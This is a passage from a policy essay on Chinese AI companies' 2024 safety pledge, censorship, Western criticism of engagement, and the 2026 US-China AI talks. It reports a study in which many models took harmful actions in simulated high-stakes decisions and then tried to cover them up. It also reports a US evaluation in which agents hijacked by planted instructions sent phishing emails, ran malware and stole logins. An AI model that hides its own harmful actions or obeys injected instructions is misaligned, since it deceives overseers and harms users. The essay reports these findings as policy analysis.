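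Axios also gives an example that supports the case for open models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American models hindered the investigation.

ByteDance's conduct is harder to interpret. In August 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a new top-level department for AI data and safety. In October, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, created an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The second team is more clearly connected to loss of control, because its job is to keep models in line with human intentions and safety constraints as they become more autonomous.

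Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a Chinese report that no other frontier laboratory in the country had a department for such risks. The plan reflects well on ByteDance, but the lack of similar departments elsewhere reflects rather poorly on the pledge, whose first clause concerns safety teams. A dedicated team for advanced risks was still a novelty 22 months after 17 companies signed it. The other companies may well have safety staff, but staff who screen content or protect data would be enough to satisfy the clause.

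The available estimate, from CMLKevin and Sun's *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (2026), is that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. CMLKevin and Sun run a Chinese AI safety community and have contacts inside the laboratories, but they were also seeking donations to fix the shortage they describe. Employees told them that project leads want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that companies think they would lose too much by slowing development. If the estimate is roughly right, ten new researchers would be a large increase for ByteDance.

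Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that Moonshot was curbing cyber offence on Kimi, although the company was not among the 17 signatories of the 2024 pledge. The pledge may therefore not be what drives such decisions. Companies that make powerful hacking models worry about them even if they never signed, and their regulators may worry too.

Outside scrutiny is growing slowly. In February 2026, CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. Ding writes in *ChinAI #351* that companies can register for CAICT's 2026 evaluations. These tests could eventually provide the verification that CAICT promised in July 2025. In an earlier round on coding models, most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

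Chinese companies are still reluctant to answer questions from foreign organizations. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not return the institute's survey, and neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral. Existential safety was the industry's weakest category.

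### Concordia AI's reports

Much of what English-speaking readers know about AI safety work in China comes from Concordia AI. Its State of AI Safety in China reports, which began in 2023, are the main attempt to measure the field. That same year, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, described China as having no AI safety field.

For the spring 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected preprints and papers from April 2023 to May 2024 that were relevant to frontier AI safety and had substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It found nearly 15 a month and identified 11 key research groups. The research was strong on robustness, which includes making models harder to trick, but there was less work on interpreting what happens inside frontier models. Researchers who tested models had also begun to look beyond toxicity, bias and "content security" to dangers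 such as power-seeking and the misuse of chemistry or biology. This shift matters for the censorship debate because "content security" is the part of AI safety that overlaps most with political control.

The 2025 edition covers governance and research from May 2024 to June 2025. Concordia AI released another edition, with an interactive website, in July 2026. Its newsletter describes papers from the earlier period. In one, researchers at Alibaba showed that a debate between two strong models can help a weaker model supervise them. In another, a group with members from Tsinghua ran 14,400 simulated high-stakes decisions with 12 leading models and found that many chose harmful actions on their own and then tried to cover them up.

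The LessWrong post was wrong, or at least soon out of date. But a count of papers is a limited measure. It includes preprints of any quality and depends on someone's judgment of what is "relevant", and a university paper on deception doesn't oblige any company to test for it. Researchers could publish fifteen papers a month while each company has five to ten safety staff.

Concordia AI is also a participant in the field it reports on. It co-wrote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and then covered the framework in its newsletter. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, and it hosts a safety forum at the conference where Chinese officials make their announcements. It is based in Beijing and depends on access to officials and companies, so it has reasons to be polite about them. Its account of the 2025 conference names its partners but no funders, so readers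 can't tell from it whether Concordia AI's funding gives it a further stake.

Even so, Concordia AI called the July 2025 disclosures generic and noted that the revised pledge never defines the frontier risks it mentions. It also publishes unflattering test results for companies in its own country.

### Evidence that points the other way

Those results come from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers models from 15 developers around the world. It tests each model's capabilities in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and areas related to loss of control, and how well its safeguards work. A model with high capability and poor safeguards gets a high Risk Index. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports the first results, which covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest index had risen by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent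 for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control.

Results varied among companies from the same country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices, but Grok, from the American company xAI, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen had early spikes in the three misuse categories and then improved, while Tencent's Hunyuan got steeply worse on biology. Only GPT and Claude consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

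In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. By August, it was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Safeguards have not kept up with capabilities despite two years of pledges, but these figures cover the whole industry, so they don't show that Chinese companies broke their promises.

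CAICT, one of the institutions behind the pledge, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a report that Ding partly translates in *ChinAI #343*. That ranking would help explain why "uncontrollable elements" could disappear from the pledge with little objection.

CnAISDA has an impressive membership but little capacity to act. It started in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and an official of China's main economic planning agency has since confirmed that it has government support. In its founding document, it calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks". But when AI Frontiers examined it in October 2025, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It was also not set up to test models or supervise companies, although many observers had expected a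 body with those powers after the Communist Party called for an "AI safety supervision system" in July 2024.

Critics of Chinese models often cite a finding from *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI systems. The Center's staff gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions meant to derail them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested, followed these instructions on average 12 times as often as agents running on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, repeats the finding.

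The 12-fold difference applies only to hijacking, where an outsider takes over an agent that is working for somebody else. The same evaluators also tested overtly malicious requests. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them, against 8 percent for the American models. The evaluators work for a government that competes with China, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. But R1-0528 came out in May 2025, five months after DeepSeek had promised rigorous red-teaming before every release, so the company either did not test for these attacks or tested for them and released the model anyway.

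## The case that the engagement is naive, and the replies

Critics of engagement have different complaints, and a good answer to one may not answer another. Alex Colville thinks Westerners misunderstand what Chinese companies mean by "safety". Human rights groups object to treating repression as a side issue, and China hawks in Washington worry mainly about helping a rival.

### Did the companies promise safety or censorship?

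Writing for the China Media Project in July 2025, Colville concluded that the companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge probably understood "safety" as the censorship standard does, with political security first. His evidence is mostly the timing and authorship of the two texts. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the signatories knew about it when they signed, and ten of the 17 contributed to it. Both texts also call for red-teaming, which in the standard includes checking a model's answers for political violations.

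He also found sample test questions that one of the main bodies behind the standard had helped create. They show how broadly the political categories can be applied. A model answering them should know that advocating for human rights can threaten state power, that negative foreign opinion of China can be a national security risk, and that academic research and public art can count as "terrorism and extremism".

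Colville then asked three chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named none and instead stated that the Chinese government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also promoted government-sponsored initiatives. He also reports that Zhipu's chatbot answered a question about democratisation in Taiwan by stating that no such process exists.

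He reports four answers in all and mentions no repeat runs and no Western model for comparison. This would be a poor basis for estimating how often Chinese models censor, though hardly anyone disputes that they do. The bigger problem is that the answers aren't evidence of what the pledge means, since a company that censors its model on Taiwan could also be testing whether the model helps people make pathogens.

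The best reply to Colville is that a company can work on two documents without meaning the same thing in both. As Concordia AI pointed out, the standard doesn't deal with frontier risks at all, so helping to write it reveals little about a company's view of them. Chinese experts who worry about those risks also often describe them in terms that cannot refer to censorship, however one reads *anquan*. For example, the statements that MIRI collected include a warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction.

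This reply is more convincing about the scientists than about the pledge. Singer and Colville both read more into the pledge than the companies wrote, since it mentions neither weapons nor core socialist values. Colville is still right that nobody should cite it as proof that 17 companies promised to prevent catastrophes.

Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, goes further in *Red Lines*, writing that Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined abroad to hide what it means at home. He notes that version 2.0 of TC260's safety framework lists "challenges to existing social order" as a risk. But the same version also covers catastrophic risks, so concealment is hardly its only purpose.

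Colville's conclusion is milder. He supports dialogue on catastrophic risks and wants Westerners to insist on openness about the political bias in models. He and Singer therefore disagree about how to read a document, and Western participants could settle much of that disagreement by asking each signatory which dangers it tests for and what it found.

### When the partner is part of the risk

The human rights objection challenges separation more directly, because some safety researchers count AI-enabled authoritarian control as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Colville cites Benjamin Hilton, an AI safety strategist, whose list of dangers includes AI helping authoritarian regimes manipulate information and shape public opinion. A regime that did this well enough might never lose power, so the harm could be irreversible even if nobody died. On this view, a scientist who sets censorship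 aside to discuss catastrophic risk with Chinese state institutes is leaving out one of the catastrophic risks.

The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) worries that China will export this kind of control. The group tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, the same month China launched its international AI organisation, WAICO, with 29 countries. The model gave a detailed evaluation of Donald Trump, but it would not evaluate Xi Jinping or explain what happened on 4 June 1989, and suggested changing the subject. HRIC fears that as such models spread, other countries will accept political conformity as an ordinary part of AI safety.

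HRIC also cites a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten leading models, including some from outside China. Asked for political criticism, the models refused 34 percent of the time if a restrictive country was involved, but only 14 percent of the time if the country was more permissive. Avoiding Chinese laboratories would not solve that problem.

Critics also question who can check Chinese promises. In July 2026 the Human Rights Foundation (HRF, 2026) drew on an article by Yaqiu Wang to argue that the lack of visible opposition to AI in China is not evidence of public consensus. The authorities have silenced the journalists, labour advocates and human rights lawyers who might have objected. In the United States, outside researchers can score companies on their voluntary commitments and publish embarrassing results, and employees can talk to reporters.

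This point is serious but applies unevenly. Concordia AI publishes poor safety scores for Chinese companies from an office in Beijing, so some scrutiny of catastrophic risk is possible there. Criticizing AI surveillance is much more dangerous, and HRF reports censorship and reprisals against people who try. But even on catastrophic risk, outsiders cannot know what worried engineers in China would have said if speaking up were safe.

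Some evidence shows how this affects the debate about AI risk itself. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 Chinese articles and posts about four well-known Western essays on advanced AI. All four essays discuss competition between the United States and China at length, but only 43 percent of the Chinese sources mention it. One outlet, Wall Street News, published a nearly complete translation of *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities".

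These cuts were probably self-censorship, since the original essays are freely accessible in China and a few writers did discuss the passages about China. Some editors may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. The same evidence also supports the case for engagement. About 85 percent of the sources presented the essays neutrally, and the Chinese coverage of Amodei's essay probably had over a million readers. Wall Street News even kept his general discussion of how authoritarians might misuse AI. Chinese readers can learn a lot about loss of control from their own media, but they are less likely to read that their government might be one of the dangers.

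The objection would defeat separation if cooperation on the shared dangers made repression worse, and some kinds of cooperation could. A method that makes a model follow its developer's rules more reliably will work for any rules, including a censor's. Schemes for identifying and monitoring users have the same problem. Screening DNA orders and agreeing not to let AI launch nuclear weapons don't have this problem, and a dissident in Shanghai would benefit from both. So the objection gives Western scientists a reason to examine what each project would add to the state's powers, and to stop saying that China cares about "the same" risks when one of them is off limits. HRF itself asks for "clear-eyed caution" in cooperating with China rather than a refusal to cooperate.

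### The Sanders panel

The strategic objection is that talks on any subject help a rival. It was raised most publicly on 29 April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill about the existential threat from AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, took part. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined from China. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng is a member of that committee and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

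The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows that the Western speakers were the more pessimistic ones. Krueger put the risk of disaster above 50 percent if nobody acts, and Tegmark thought it was probably a lot higher than 20 percent. Zeng agreed that the danger was real. He said nobody had scientific evidence or a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and that a mathematical proof of complete safety might be impossible. He also saw no reason to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. But he disagreed with Krueger about the longer term and hoped that a superintelligence could become "super altruistic" if humans set it a better example.

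Xue spoke mostly about politics. He called international efforts fragmented, and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. He rejected the "inaccurate narrative" that the two countries are in an AI race, and wanted them to find "safe zones" for cooperation, such as joint safety standards and protocols. When Sanders asked how China regulates AI risks, Xue cited the interim measures on generative AI, among other laws, and said that companies and governments should stop playing cat and mouse. He didn't mention that those measures require adherence to core socialist values, an omission that clearly illustrates the point made by critics like Colville.

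Criticism began before the panel met. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, and the investor Marc Andreessen objected to the Chinese guests. Fox News covered criticism of Sanders for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy and noted that Xue and Zeng wanted the United Nations to help create guardrails.

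Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He added that competition did not rule out cooperation on making AI safe.

That answers the charge that the meeting was improper, but not the worry about what Beijing gains. A president can bargain in talks, whereas a panel mainly gives its guests an audience. If the United States is ahead, China would benefit from an American slowdown that Chinese companies ignored, and someone who wanted that might well tell senators that there is no race. But Zeng said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement against building superintelligence, and a halt like that would apply to Chinese laboratories too. The discussion was also public and covered general risks, so it is hard to see what technical advantage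 China could have gained from it.

### Keeping the lead first

Remler's June 2026 CNAS report gives a fuller version of the strategic case. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work, and he argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse the Party. If so, a Chinese laboratory's promise can be relied on only while the Party wants it kept. Remler also thinks Beijing favours the UN because it can build coalitions of developing countries there and exclude nongovernmental organisations. He complains that Western safety researchers have fixated on American models and given Chinese developers "a free pass".

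Remler's remedies are compatible with engagement. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The department had so far published three, all weeks or months late. He also proposes classified adversarial testing and monthly meetings with allies. None of his six recommendations concerns talks with China, and better knowledge of Chinese models would help American negotiators. Coefficient Giving, which funded Remler, is also a major funder of AI safety research, so this is partly an argument within the same community.

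Anthropic is the clearest example of a safety-minded organisation that prioritises an American lead in AI. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, it published a report arguing that advanced chips are still essential for training frontier models. It warned that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in export controls, computers rented abroad and distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model) to get within a few months of American laboratories. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the report.

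The safety argument for this position is that a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and test a dangerous model, while one that is nearly level may not dare. The position also addresses the human rights worry, since it would keep the strongest systems away from a government that Amodei thinks could build an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, because Chinese companies compete with it and the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

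Amodei does not oppose agreements with China. In September 2026 he asked the UN Security Council to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to build ways of verifying them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he also proposed a global alert system. Chip controls and agreements are compatible if the controls preserve the lead and the agreements address dangers that a lead cannot remove.

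Chinese scholars see more tension between export controls and cooperation. AI Safety in China summarises the view of Cai Cuihong of the Fudan centre, who argues that the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails. Her centre also calls chips the most verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. Export controls may therefore make China less willing to cooperate, though they did not stop the two governments from talking in 2026.

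### The government talks of 2026

Two weeks after the Sanders panel, Bessent was himself in Beijing helping to arrange AI talks. The American and Chinese governments had held one such meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, but the second round never took place after Trump returned to office. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment thought scepticism about official dialogue was fair. They still wanted AI on the agenda because they thought Chinese models would probably soon match the American ones that were finding software flaws experts had missed for decades.

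At the May summit Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI. Bessent said the aim was a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which is close to what the IDAIS scientists had discussed in London a month earlier. He defended the talks by saying "we are in the lead", and told CNBC that the Chinese were substantially behind. The Fudan centre was less sure, noting that the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on one popular benchmark in March. If Bessent's justification depends on a large lead, it weakens as China catches up, just when the risks from Chinese models are growing.

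Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue followed in September, as part of the trade consultations. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that after his summit with Xi that week, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dedicated AI dialogue in November.

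Bessent said before the November meeting that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

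It is unclear whether the separate November session took place. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, and afterwards Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described a firmer result, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement, but reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

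The talks count against the blanket claim that discussing AI safety with China is a dangerous fantasy, since Bessent, one of the panel's leading critics, now does it himself. They don't prove him inconsistent, because he has always put American leadership first and, unlike Tegmark and Krueger, can withhold chips.

Evidence on whether Beijing uses talks to win concessions is mixed. During the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips. But Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the November meeting, and the leaders still met. Beijing also has not obviously tried to control the agenda. Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS), complained that China had not publicly set out clear objectives, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

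The fear that China will deceive its partners remains untested, because a promise of "minimum guardrails" is too vague for either government to break. A channel for reporting AI incidents would be a better test, and here censorship bears on catastrophic risk. HRIC records that after a dam breach in Guangxi in 2026 left more than 26 people dead, Chinese censors deleted posts questioning why the dam had failed. The Chinese government might still tell the US government privately what it hides from its own citizens. But officials in Beijing would first have to hear about an AI accident from the company or province responsible, and people who expect to be punished for bad news may not report it quickly.
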